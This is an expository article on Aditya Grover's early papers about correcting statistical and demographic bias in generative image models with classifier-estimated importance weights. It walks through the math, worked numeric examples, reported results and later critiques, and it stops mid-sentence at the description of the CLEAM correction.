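# Aditya Grover's early work on bias and fairness in generative models

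## Two kinds of bias and the method used against both

Aditya Grover is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He works on generative models, which learn a probability distribution from examples and produce new samples from it. He completed his doctorate at Stanford under Stefano Ermon in 2020 with the dissertation *Learning to represent and reason under limited supervision*, and joined the UCLA faculty in 2021, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Aditya Grover Receives Top Early Career AI Award* (2025).

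As a doctoral student, Grover co-wrote two papers about generative models whose outputs follow the wrong distribution. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes how to correct for differences between an already trained model's output and its training data. The project began during an internship at Microsoft Research and was presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Grover, Choi and colleagues, 2019) describes how to train a model on skewed data so that its output matches a small reference dataset. It circulated as a draft in 2019 and was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, with Kristy Choi and Grover as joint first authors. Both papers use a statistical technique called importance weighting and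 find the weights in the same way.

### Generative models, GANs and FID

Suppose the examples are photographs of faces drawn from an unknown distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, written $\theta$, to bring the distribution it produces, $p_\theta$, as close to $p_{\text{data}}$ as possible.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. If both networks are flexible enough and training reaches its optimum, the generator reproduces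 the data distribution and the discriminator outputs one half for every image.

A GAN can generate images of faces, but it provides no way to look up how likely the model is to generate any particular face. This makes the model harder to correct, because the standard correction requires those probabilities.

It also makes GANs hard to score. The usual answer is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proposed. They passed real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify the everyday objects in the ImageNet dataset, and recorded the activations of one of its late layers. These activations are a list of numbers describing what is in each picture. They then compared the two clouds of numbers by mean and covariance:

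$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those for real images, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A score of zero means the two clouds have the same mean and covariance, so lower is better. When Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of faces, the score rose steadily as the damage increased.

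FID has become less reliable for judging the best image generators. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that held-out real photographs from ImageNet score 1.68 against the training set, while many recent generators score better, at around 1.5 or less, even though their images remain easy to tell from real ones. This is mostly a problem for newer work, since the models in Grover's 2019 paper scored far worse. The 2020 paper's use of FID on faces is a more relevant worry. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) points out that FID's features come from ImageNet, and that several studies have found them misleading on datasets as different from ImageNet as human faces are.

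FID also reduces everything to one number, so a model that makes sharp faces in the wrong proportions of men and women can score about as well as one that makes slightly blurry faces in the right proportions. Separating these failures requires defining "wrong proportions," and the word "bias" can be confusing here.

### Two senses of "bias"

In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is wrong on average. In their 2019 paper, Grover and colleagues use the word in this sense, calling a generative model biased if statistics computed from its samples differ from those of the true data distribution. A model that generates blue cars too often is biased by this definition, even if no one is harmed.

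In the social sense, bias means that some group of people is under-represented or gets worse treatment. The 2020 paper opens with this sense, with Grover and colleagues worrying about datasets skewed by race and gender and about the discriminatory systems that could result. (Grover had already worked on fairness from another angle: Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, with Grover among the co-authors, encoded data so that later users could learn little about a person's sensitive attributes from it, which concerns representations and involves no generation of new data.)

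The two senses of bias can conflict. Suppose a dataset has 90 photographs of women and 10 of men. A model that learns it perfectly will produce 90% women and have no statistical bias relative to its data, but someone who wanted equal numbers would still call it biased. A model that produced 50% women from the same data would satisfy that person but be badly biased in the statistical sense.

Choosing a target distribution reconciles the two kinds of bias. Once someone sets the target at half women and half men, "too few men" is an error in an average, and ordinary statistical tools apply, although they can't determine what the target should be.

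In *Mitigating Bias in Generative Modeling*, a Caltech seminar on 30 October 2019, Grover (2019) distinguished model bias from dataset bias. Model bias occurs when imperfect learning makes a model's output differ from its training data. Some of it is close to unavoidable because, as Grover and colleagues note, existing theory implies that learning a distribution without bias is either impossible or requires a prohibitive amount of data. Dataset bias is already in the training data, so a model that learned the data perfectly would reproduce it in full. The 90/10 model above has dataset bias relative to an even target and no model bias. If its output were 95% women, it would have both.

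Grover presented importance weighting as a single approach to both problems, which have the same form. Samples are plentiful from one distribution, $q$, but the distribution of interest is another, $p$. For model bias, $q$ is the trained model and $p$ is the data. For dataset bias, $q$ is the skewed training data and $p$ is the target. The 2019 paper weights finished samples, while the 2020 paper weights training examples.

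### Importance weighting

Suppose one wants the average of some quantity $f(x)$ under $p$, but has samples only from $q$. Write the average as an integral, then multiply and divide by $q(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)] = \int p(x) f(x)\,dx = \int q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average under $q$, so one can estimate it by drawing samples from $q$, multiplying each value of $f$ by the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, and taking the mean. The weight is a density ratio that measures how much more probable $x$ is under the target $p$ than under $q$, the distribution that produced it. The estimate is unbiased if the ratio is exact.

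Both papers credit the idea to Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who in 1952 showed how to estimate population totals from surveys in which some people are more likely to be selected than others. In their method, a person with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five people.

In the running example, $q$ is the 90/10 dataset and $p$ is the 50/50 target. If the two differ only in their proportions of women and men, every photograph of a woman gets the weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556, and every photograph of a man gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The 90 women then count as 90 × 0.556 ≈ 50 and the 10 men as 10 × 5 = 50.

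The same weights also correct other averages. Suppose 10% of the women and 30% of the men wear glasses (invented numbers). The raw dataset has 9 women and 3 men in glasses, or 12%, while an evenly split population would have 20%. Weighting gives 9 × 0.556 + 3 × 5 = 20 out of 100, which matches the evenly split population even though the weights don't take glasses into account.

Weights also chain together, which is why one method can in principle deal with both biases in the same model:

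$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)} \times \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

The first factor on the right corrects dataset bias and the second corrects model bias. For the model that drifted to 95% women, a generated man gets a weight of 5 × (0.10/0.05) = 10, so five men in a hundred samples again count as 50.

### Getting the weights from a classifier

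So far the weights have come from known proportions. In practice, nobody knows $p(x)$ or $q(x)$ for a photograph, because the data distribution is unknown and a GAN's density can't feasibly be computed. In the setting of the 2020 paper, even the labels "man" and "woman" are missing during training. Only two sets of samples are available.

That turns out to be enough. Take $n_p$ samples from $p$ and label them 1, take $n_q$ samples from $q$ and label them 0, mix them, and train a classifier to output the probability $c(x)$ that a sample carries the label 1. By Bayes' rule, the ideal classifier outputs

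$$c(x) = \frac{n_p\,p(x)}{n_p\,p(x) + n_q\,q(x)}$$

Dividing by $1 - c(x)$ removes the denominator and leaves the odds, $c(x)/(1-c(x)) = n_p\,p(x) / (n_q\,q(x))$. Rearranged, this is the weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{n_q}{n_p} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}$$

The weight equals the classifier's odds times the ratio of the two sample sizes. The calculation uses no densities, which is why the 2019 method is called likelihood-free importance weighting (LFIW). This step also predates both papers, which cite the 2012 book *Density Ratio Estimation in Machine Learning* by Masashi Sugiyama, Taiji Suzuki and Takafumi Kanamori.

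In the photograph example, combining 100 photographs from the skewed dataset with 100 from an even one gives 140 women and 60 men. Fifty of the women come from the even dataset, so the ideal classifier outputs 50/140 = 0.357 for a photograph of a woman. Fifty of the men do too, so it outputs 50/60 = 0.833 for a photograph of a man. The odds are 0.357/0.643 = 0.556 and 0.833/0.167 = 5, the same weights as before. The classifier needs no gender labels to produce these weights, because it is trained to tell the two datasets apart and they differ in gender.

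If the even set is much smaller, the correction for sample size matters. With 1,000 skewed photographs and 100 even ones, the classifier's output for a photograph of a man drops to 50/150 = 0.333, because skewed data now dominates the mixture. The odds are 0.5, and multiplying them by 1,000/100 brings the weight back to 5.

Even the ideal classifier would name the correct pile for only 140 of the 200 photographs in the equal-sized case, or 70%. High accuracy would be a bad sign, since it would mean that the piles barely overlap. The method instead needs the classifier to be calibrated, so that among photographs with an output of 0.8, about 80% come from the target pile. Small errors in high outputs change the odds a lot. A classifier that outputs 0.95 for men instead of 0.833 gives odds of 19 instead of 5, so each man counts nearly four times too much. For this reason, Grover and colleagues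 use calibrated classifiers in the 2019 experiments, and in the 2020 paper they advise checking calibration on held-out data before trusting the weights.

The classifier will also learn any other difference between the two sets. If the even set came from a studio and the skewed set from phone cameras, studio-lit photos would get higher weights, as would photos of men. Whether that is an error depends on whether studio lighting belongs in the target.

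A GAN already contains such a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best discriminator for a fixed generator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the generator's distribution. This is the formula for $c(x)$ with equal sample sizes. GAN training uses the discriminator to improve the generator, but in the 2019 paper Grover and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and train a separate classifier to measure its remaining errors.

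### What weighting cannot supply

Weighting can only change how much existing samples count. If the dataset contains no men, $q(x)$ is zero for every photograph of a man, the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is undefined, and the weighted dataset still contains no men. Formally, Grover and colleagues require that $f(x)p(x)$ be zero wherever $q(x)$ is zero. A simpler and stricter condition is that $q(x)$ be nonzero wherever $p(x)$ is nonzero, or in technical language, that the support of $q$ include the support of $p$. For dataset bias, Grover and colleagues assume that the skewed data and the target have the same support.

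Weighting runs into trouble well before the number of men reaches zero. Ten men with a weight of 5 count as fifty, but they still have only ten men's variety in age, hair and expression. Survey statisticians have a standard measure of this loss, the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 90/10 dataset it is 36, so the 100 weighted photographs estimate averages roughly as well as 36 drawn evenly from women and men. With 99 women and one man, the man's weight is 50 and the effective sample size falls to about 4.

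The condition can fail for model bias, because GANs tend to drop parts of their training data. Heusel and colleagues describe "mode collapsing", in which a generator puts most of its probability on a few prototypes and loses the variety of the real data. If a GAN trained on the 90/10 dataset stopped producing bearded men, the classifier could give the remaining men larger weights, but reweighting could not restore the bearded ones.

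## Correcting a trained model by weighting its samples

In the 2019 paper, Grover and colleagues weight an already trained model's samples using the odds of a classifier that tells them from real data. An average over the data distribution then becomes a weighted average over $T$ generated samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat{w}(x_i)\,f(x_i)$$

The hat on $\hat{w}$ marks the weight as an estimate, since no real classifier is ideal. Real data is limited, but a model can generate as many samples as computing resources allow. If the model is close to the data, the extra samples can make the average of $f$ more accurate than averaging over the real data directly.

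### Keeping the weights under control

Generated images often contain artifacts. Because of one, a classifier may assign an otherwise good image a 0.001 probability of being real, which gives the image a weight of about 0.001. If this happens often, a few samples dominate the average and the result changes a lot from batch to batch. Grover and colleagues propose three adjustments. As an invented example to illustrate them, suppose three generated samples have weights of 2, 1 and 0.25, and $f$ equals 10, 20 and 40. The unweighted average is 23.3, and the formula above gives (20 + 20 + 10)/3 = 16.7.

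- Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples, which gives 50/3.25 = 15.4. If the classifier makes every weight too large by the same factor, the error cancels.
- Flattening raises each weight to a power $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ all weights equal 1 and there is no correction, while $\alpha = 1$ keeps the weights as they are. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 1.41, 1 and 0.5, and the average is 18.0.
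- Clipping sets a floor $\beta$ and raises any smaller weight to it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weight of 0.25 becomes 0.5 and the average is 20.

Flattening and clipping give up some of the correction in the hope of a steadier estimate. Self-normalisation worked best overall, so Grover and colleagues used it in their main experiments. (Flattening returns in the 2020 paper, where it adjusts the weights on training examples.)

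### Drawing corrected samples

Weighted averages don't produce individual images, so the paper generates them with sampling-importance-resampling (SIR), which draws a batch of samples from the model, computes their weights, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. For three samples with weights of 2, 1 and 0.25, the probabilities are 2/3.25 = 0.615, 1/3.25 = 0.308 and 0.25/3.25 = 0.077.

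A batch of one reproduces the original model because there is nothing to choose between. As the batch grows, the output approaches a new distribution, $p_{\theta,\phi}(x)$, which is proportional to $p_\theta(x)\hat{w}(x)$. Microsoft's blog post about the paper, *Are all samples created equal?*, describes the choice of batch size as a trade-off between accuracy and computing time.

### When weighting improves the fit

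Bad weights can make a model worse. The paper measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over real data of $\log(p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_\theta(x))$, which is zero when the two distributions match. Define the improvement as the divergence before weighting minus the divergence after it:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta) - D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_{\theta,\phi}) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log \hat{w}(x)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\hat{w}(x)]$$

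The right-hand side follows because the corrected density is $p_\theta(x)\hat{w}(x)$ divided by the mean weight of generated samples. Each real data point therefore gains $\log \hat{w}(x)$ in log-probability and loses the log of that mean. The fit is at least as good as before exactly when the mean of $\log \hat{w}$ over real data is at least the log of the mean of $\hat{w}$ over generated data. (The paper defines the change as after minus before and then loses a minus sign in the derivation, but the condition itself is correct with the definition used here.)

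The log of a mean is hard to estimate without bias from a finite batch, so Grover and colleagues offer two simpler tests. The mean of $\hat{w}$ should be at least as high on real data as on generated data, and so should the mean of $\log \hat{w}$. Both conditions are necessary for an improvement, but together they are not sufficient.

For example, suppose the data is half women and half men, and a model generates 60% women. The correct weights are 0.833 for women and 1.25 for men, so a man should count 1.5 times as much as a woman. An overconfident classifier instead gives women a weight of 1 and men a weight of 4. The mean weight is 2.5 on real data and 2.2 on generated data, and the mean log weight is 0.69 on real data and 0.55 on generated data, so these weights pass both tests. But 0.69 is below log 2.2 = 0.79, so they fail the full condition. The corrected model generates 73% men, which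 is further from an even split than the original 40%.

### What the experiments found

Grover and colleagues first corrected two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. One was PixelCNN++, which generates images pixel by pixel and can compute their probabilities, and the other was SNGAN, a GAN. The classifier was a small network that received Inception features instead of raw pixels, which made it less sensitive to low-level artifacts. They drew 10,000 samples from each model and computed FID and two related scores, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID, lower is better) and the Inception Score (higher is better). They also compared real images with other real images to get a reference value for each score.

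| | Real images | PixelCNN++, unweighted | PixelCNN++, weighted | SNGAN, unweighted | SNGAN, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.20 | 58.70 | 55.83 | 20.40 | 17.29 |
| KID | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.094 | 0.073 |
| Inception Score | 11.09 | 5.16 | 6.68 | 8.33 | 8.57 |

All six scores improved. The "bias reduction" figures in the paper's abstract, 23.35% for PixelCNN++ and 13.48% for SNGAN, are averages of the percentage changes in the three scores. On FID, the weights closed only about 5% of the gap to real images for PixelCNN++ and about 20% for SNGAN. The classifier used features from the same network as the scores, so the weights were well suited to correcting the errors that the scores measure. Grover and colleagues note that the corrected scores remain clearly short of the reference values, and conclude that the method reduces bias without removing it.

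Their next experiment tested whether the weights help with a practical task, classifying handwritten characters. The Omniglot dataset has more than 1,600 classes of characters but only 20 examples of each, so extra training data should help. They trained a GAN to produce new variants of existing characters and used these to train a classifier. Adding unweighted generated data to the real data left accuracy almost unchanged, at 66.00% compared with 66.03% for real data alone. When they weighted each generated character, accuracy rose to 68.18%. Training on generated data alone gave only about 44%, with or without weighting.

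The lowest-weighted characters were mostly malformed, but some looked fine. Grover and colleagues suspect that the classifier detected artifacts, such as a tiny blurry speck, that show a character was generated but don't make it a bad example of its class.

The last experiment was on policy evaluation, which estimates how well a rule for controlling a robot would perform without running it. Grover and colleagues took logs from a different control rule, trained a model to predict the robot's next state from its current state and action, and simulated the new rule inside that model. Because small prediction errors accumulate during a simulation, they also trained a classifier to tell real transitions from predicted ones and used it to weight each step. The weight of a simulated run was the product of the weights of its 100 steps.

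They tried this on three simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and report that error fell by 50.25%. For Swimmer, weighting changed the estimated total reward from 100.4 to 25.7, compared with a true value of 36.7. The estimates for the other two robots improved less. HalfCheetah's rose from 204.0 to 217.8, compared with a true value of 241.7, and HumanoidStandup's rose from 8,417 to 9,372, compared with 14,170.

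### Where the weights went wrong

Multiplying 100 weights is risky because small errors compound. If a classifier is slightly off and gives every step in a run a weight of 1.05, the run's weight is $1.05^{100} \approx 131$. With 0.95 at every step, it is about 0.006. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. For HumanoidStandup, weighting raised the standard error from 28 to 375. Grover and colleagues also tried weighting each step's reward separately, without multiplying the weights along the run. This gave better estimates for HalfCheetah (229.1) and HumanoidStandup (10,612) but a worse one for Swimmer (19.4).

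Plain weights can also fail without any multiplication. In an appendix, Grover and colleagues estimated the average of each of 2,048 Inception features over the CIFAR-10 test images, using 10,000 generated images, and recorded how far off each estimator was on average:

| Average bias | No correction | Plain weights | Self-normalised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.0330 | 0.1359 | 0.0240 |
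| SNGAN | 0.0257 | 0.0297 | 0.0178 |

For PixelCNN++, the basic formula at the start of this section made the bias four times as large as it was without correction, probably because the estimated weights were wrong by a common factor, which self-normalisation cancels. (The appendix text describes the uncorrected estimator as less biased than the self-normalised one, but its table shows the opposite.) The biases were almost the same with 5,000 images as with 10,000, so the problem lay in the weights and more samples would not have fixed it.

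Self-normalisation also had a drawback. It raised the variance for PixelCNN++ about thirtyfold, although total error still fell by more than half. Clipping did poorly. Light flattening with $\alpha = 0.25$ gave the lowest bias for SNGAN (0.0096) but tripled the bias for PixelCNN++. Someone applying the method to a new model would have to test the variants to choose one.

### From weighting samples to steering them

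The image scores in the 2019 paper are now of historical interest, because diffusion models do far better. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density, which points towards more probable images. (This "score" is unrelated to scores such as FID.)

Resampling can only choose among finished images. In a diffusion model, the same density ratio can change an image while it is forming. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models*, start from an identity that holds at every noise level $t$:

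$$\nabla \log p_{\text{data}}^{t}(x) = \nabla \log p_\theta^{t}(x) + \nabla \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}^{t}(x)}{p_\theta^{t}(x)}$$

The last term is the gradient of the log importance weight. Kim and colleagues freeze the trained model and train a classifier to distinguish real from generated images with varying amounts of noise. At each sampling step, they add the gradient of the classifier's log odds to the model's score. They interpret this as importance weighting that doesn't require discarding samples.

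On CIFAR-10, discriminator guidance improved FID from 2.03 to 1.77. On ImageNet it reached 1.83, close to the 1.68 of held-out real photographs. Training the CIFAR-10 classifier took about ten minutes, compared with 480 hours for the diffusion model. In theory, an ideal classifier would remove the model's score error, but this doesn't guarantee that a real one will help.

*Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) shows how discriminator guidance can do harm. Standard training rewards a classifier for accurate probabilities, but guidance uses the slope of their log odds. If the classifier's output oscillates rapidly around the right answer, that slope is useless even though the output is accurate. The paper proves that such a classifier can have an arbitrarily low training loss while the guided model ends up arbitrarily far from the data.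 It also shows that overfitting tends to produce these oscillations, especially when the generated images are already close to real ones, which is when one would want a final correction.

Their remedy trains the slope directly. In their CIFAR-10 tests, FID was 1.96 with no guidance, 1.94 with standard guidance and 1.91 with theirs, so both gains were much smaller than the one Kim and colleagues found. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) proves a similar negative result for classifiers that steer a model towards a chosen label, but notes that the noise in diffusion models smooths the distributions, which helps supply the missing regularity.

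Steering can also correct proportions, such as how often a model draws each kind of object. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) uses a classifier trained on the data's classes to adjust a diffusion model's score towards target proportions. Two rounds of correction reduced class imbalance from 0.134 to 0.051, close to the 0.048 expected from sampling noise alone. FID barely changed, from 12.93 to 12.98. The method assumes that the model draws each class correctly and only gets the proportions wrong.

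Plain weighting remains in use outside image generation. *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates* (2026) corrects a generator in part by training a classifier on real and synthetic observations and scaling the resulting weights to average one. The study includes an application to predicting cardiac arrest outcomes. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) applies learned weights to statistical inference and clips them because noisy ratio estimates can make the raw weights unstable.

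### When classifier-based ratios fail

All these methods depend on a classifier's odds being close to the true density ratio. Xu, Wei and Ma warn in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) that the estimates can be badly biased when the two sets of samples differ in size or barely overlap. They cite evidence from *Two-sample Comparison through Additive Tree Models for Density Ratios* (Awaya, Xu and Ma, 2025), which compared a standard boosted-tree classifier with similar trees trained to estimate the ratio directly.

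In one 20-dimensional test with 5,000 samples on each side, the classifier's mean squared error in the log ratio was 0.061, against 0.049 for the direct method. With 9,000 samples on one side and 1,000 on the other, the errors were 0.139 and 0.090. Awaya and colleagues trace part of the difference to where training starts. The classifier begins by giving every point a probability of one half, which becomes a ratio of 9 or 1/9 instead of 1 after the correction for sample size. If training stops early, the estimate stays too close to that starting ratio. This result is for boosted trees, and neural networks like those in the 2019 paper may behave differently. The classifier still did far better than two older methods that estimate the ratio directly, whose errors were above 0.5 in the same test.

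Poor overlap is harder to fix. Where one distribution has almost no samples, a neural network has to extrapolate, and the true ratio may be very large. Xu and colleagues therefore replace $p/q$ with $2p/(p+q)$, which always lies between 0 and 2. This bound makes the new ratio more stable for finding where a generator goes wrong, but the ratio can't directly replace the importance weight in the averages above.

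*Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (Liu, 2026) comes close to directly testing the 2019 recipe. The task was to adapt a trained diffusion model that infers a simulator's hidden settings from its output, after a change in either the simulator or the expected range of settings. Liu measured how well a classifier could tell the adapted model's samples from correct ones, where 0.5 means it could only guess. In one case, the score was 0.724 without correction, 0.816 with classifier weights and SIR, and 0.531 with discriminator guidance and an extra refinement step. Weighting with SIR did worse than no correction in all seven comparisons.

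These shifts in the target were deliberate, so the distributions were probably further apart than those of a good generator and its training data. But guidance also failed when the target samples covered only part of the range. In the part they missed, it did worse than the model with no correction, scoring 0.859 against 0.638.

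## Training a fairer model with a small reference dataset

In the 2020 paper, Grover and colleagues apply the weights to training examples. The large, skewed dataset might be faces scraped from the internet, while the small reference dataset must be representative enough to stand in for the target. Neither dataset has group labels, so the only supervision is knowing which dataset each photograph came from, which is why the title describes the supervision as weak.

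### The algorithm

1. Train a density-ratio classifier to tell reference photographs from skewed ones.
2. Give each skewed photograph a weight equal to the classifier's odds that it came from the reference dataset.
3. Give every reference photograph a weight of 1.
4. Combine the two datasets and train the generative model on random batches, multiplying each photograph's loss by its weight.

For a batch $B$ and a per-photograph loss $\ell$, the model minimises

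$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x_i \in B}\hat{w}(x_i)\,\ell(x_i,\theta)$$

A GAN uses its training photographs only to train the discriminator. A man's photograph with a weight of 5 therefore counts five times when the discriminator learns what real faces look like, and the generator adapts to the discriminator.

The classifier's odds need no correction for sample size because Grover and colleagues trained it on batches with equal numbers of examples from each dataset. When the batches were not balanced, the classifier learned to label every photograph as coming from the skewed dataset.

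Suppose a skewed dataset has 900 photographs of women and 100 of men, and a reference dataset has 50 of each. Weighting each skewed photograph of a woman by 0.556 and each of a man by 5 makes both groups count as about 500 photographs. Adding the reference photographs brings each group to about 550. Both parts of the combined dataset now match the target balance, so the model can learn from all 1,100 photographs without learning the skew.

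Grover and colleagues compare this weighting method with three simpler options. Training on the combined data with equal weights uses every photograph, but the model learns the mixture, which in this example is 86% women. Training on the reference dataset alone has the right target but too little data, and never produced recognisable faces in their experiments. The third option trains one model on both datasets, with each photograph labelled by its dataset, and then generates images using the reference label. This reduced the skew less than weighting did. Grover and colleagues suspect that the label gives the model too little information to learn what differs between the two datasets.

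### How good the classifier can get

The paper's Theorem 1 gives the lowest loss that any density-ratio classifier can reach, under two assumptions. The first is that the datasets differ only in group proportions, so that photographs of women, for example, follow the same distribution in both. The second is that the groups don't overlap, so every possible photograph belongs to exactly one. All photographs in a group $z$ then have the same density ratio, which depends only on $b(z) = p_{\text{bias}}(z)/p_{\text{ref}}(z)$, the group's share of the skewed data divided by its share of the reference data. With equal numbers from each dataset, the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is

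$$L^* = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_z\left[p_{\text{ref}}(z)\log\frac{1}{1+b(z)} + p_{\text{bias}}(z)\log\frac{b(z)}{1+b(z)}\right]$$

In the 90/10 example, $b$ is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for women and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for men. (The paper loosely gives $b = 0.9$, which is the share of women, not the ratio.) The ideal classifier outputs 0.357 for women and 0.833 for men, and its average loss is 0.6518 on women and 0.4506 on men. Women make up 70% of the combined data, so the overall loss is 0.7 × 0.6518 + 0.3 × 0.4506 = 0.591. The trained classifier's loss was 0.605, while outputting 0.5 for every image would give log 2 = 0.693.

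Grover and colleagues also tested an 80/20 split, where their classifier reached a loss of 0.650 and the best possible was 0.642, and a split by both gender and hair colour, where it reached 0.654 and the best possible was 0.619. They describe all of their results as very close to the best possible. But the classifier achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over guessing in the two gender tests, and only about half with gender and hair colour. These losses are for a reference dataset as large as the skewed one, which is the easiest case.

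The theorem's first assumption held by design, because both datasets came from the same collection of celebrity photographs. A real reference dataset would probably come from somewhere else. Suppose 80% of the reference photographs have studio lighting, compared with 20% of the skewed ones, and lighting is unrelated to gender. Studio lighting multiplies a photograph's weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and other lighting multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25:

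| Weight | Studio lighting | Other lighting |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2.22 | 0.14 |
| Man | 20 | 1.25 |

A studio portrait of a woman now gets a larger weight than a phone picture of a man, even though men are the underrepresented group. The weighted data is still half men, but 80% of it is studio portraits. For 100 skewed photographs, the effective sample size falls from 36 to 11. Differences in camera, cropping or image compression would have the same effect. With enough of these differences, the classifier could separate the datasets almost perfectly, and nearly all the skewed photographs would get weights close to zero.

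The theorem offers a partial safeguard. If the loss on held-out photographs is well below the theoretical minimum, the classifier has found some difference other than group proportions. But computing the minimum requires the group shares in both datasets, which someone with unlabelled data may not know.

### Results on faces

To score the results, Grover and colleagues introduced the fairness discrepancy. An attribute classifier, trained separately with labels and used only for evaluation, estimates the probability $p(u \mid x)$ that image $x$ belongs to each group $u$. The discrepancy is the distance between the average estimates for the reference distribution and for the model:

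$$f(p_{\text{ref}}, p_\theta) = \left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[p(u \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[p(u \mid x)] \right\rVert_2$$

If the attribute classifier assigns each image to a single group, the discrepancy is the distance between the model's group shares and the target shares. A model that generates 70% women when the target is an even split is off by 0.2 for women and 0.2 for men, so its discrepancy is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.283$.

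The main experiments used BigGAN, a large GAN, on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 labelled yes-or-no attributes. The labels served only to build the datasets and to train the attribute classifier. The reference dataset was 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the size of the skewed one. Averaged over these four sizes, weighting reduced the discrepancy by:

| Skewed dataset | Compared with equal weights | Compared with conditioning on the dataset |
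|---|---|---|
| 90% women | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| 80% women | 23.9% | 12.2% |
| Gender and black hair | 32.5% | 4.4% |

The 34.6% in the abstract is the average of the third result and the mean of the two gender results. In a sample of 100 images from the 90/10 test, the attribute classifier counted 52 women and 48 men. In the test with gender and hair colour, it counted 37 women and 20 men without black hair, and 22 women and 21 men with it. The advantage over conditioning nearly disappeared in this last test, where the density-ratio classifier was also furthest from its optimum.

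The averages include a reference dataset that wasn't small. The error bars come from drawing new images from the trained models, so they don't show how much the result would change with retraining.

Image quality fell slightly. Grover and colleagues measured FID against a balanced set of photographs, but warn that the metric may still favour models trained on more data with little correction. They also acknowledge that giving a few photographs large weights reduces variety.

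Another experiment tested whether the generated faces could help train a classifier to predict CelebA's "attractive" label without treating men and women differently. The measure of fairness was the demographic parity gap, which usually means the difference between groups in how often a classifier gives the positive answer, although the paper's wording describes a difference between two classifiers. Adding images from an equally weighted GAN to the skewed real data gave 79% accuracy and a gap of 0.032. With images from the weighted GAN, the gap fell to 0.002 and accuracy fell to 75%. The gap was only 0.038 with real data alone, so the weighting lowered accuracy by four points to remove a gap that was already small.

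Later work on this use of generated images has moved to diffusion models. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) trains classifiers on generated images before fine-tuning them on biased real ones. When the bias ratio in the real data was 0.999, these classifiers lost much less accuracy than traditional debiasing methods did.

### Can the attribute classifier be trusted?

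Every discrepancy above depends on an attribute classifier that sometimes gets the group wrong. To measure the effect of these mistakes, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 9,000 images from each of two GANs. For one GAN, StyleGAN2, the human labels gave 64.2% women, while an attribute classifier with about 97% accuracy gave 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%. They compare this error with a 2.35% improvement in fairness that they attribute to the 2020 paper, and conclude that classifier error casts doubt on earlier results.

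Small errors can shift the count because they don't always cancel. Suppose a model generates exactly half women, and the attribute classifier recognises 95% of the women and 99% of the men. It counts 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 correctly as women and adds 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 men by mistake. The measured share is 0.48, so a perfectly balanced model appears skewed towards men. In general, if $p$ is the true share of women and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the accuracies on women and men, the measured share is

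$$\hat{p} = p\,\alpha_0 + (1-p)(1-\alpha_1)$$

The correction that Teo and colleagues propose, called Classifier Error-Aware Measurement (CLEAM), solves this for $p$:

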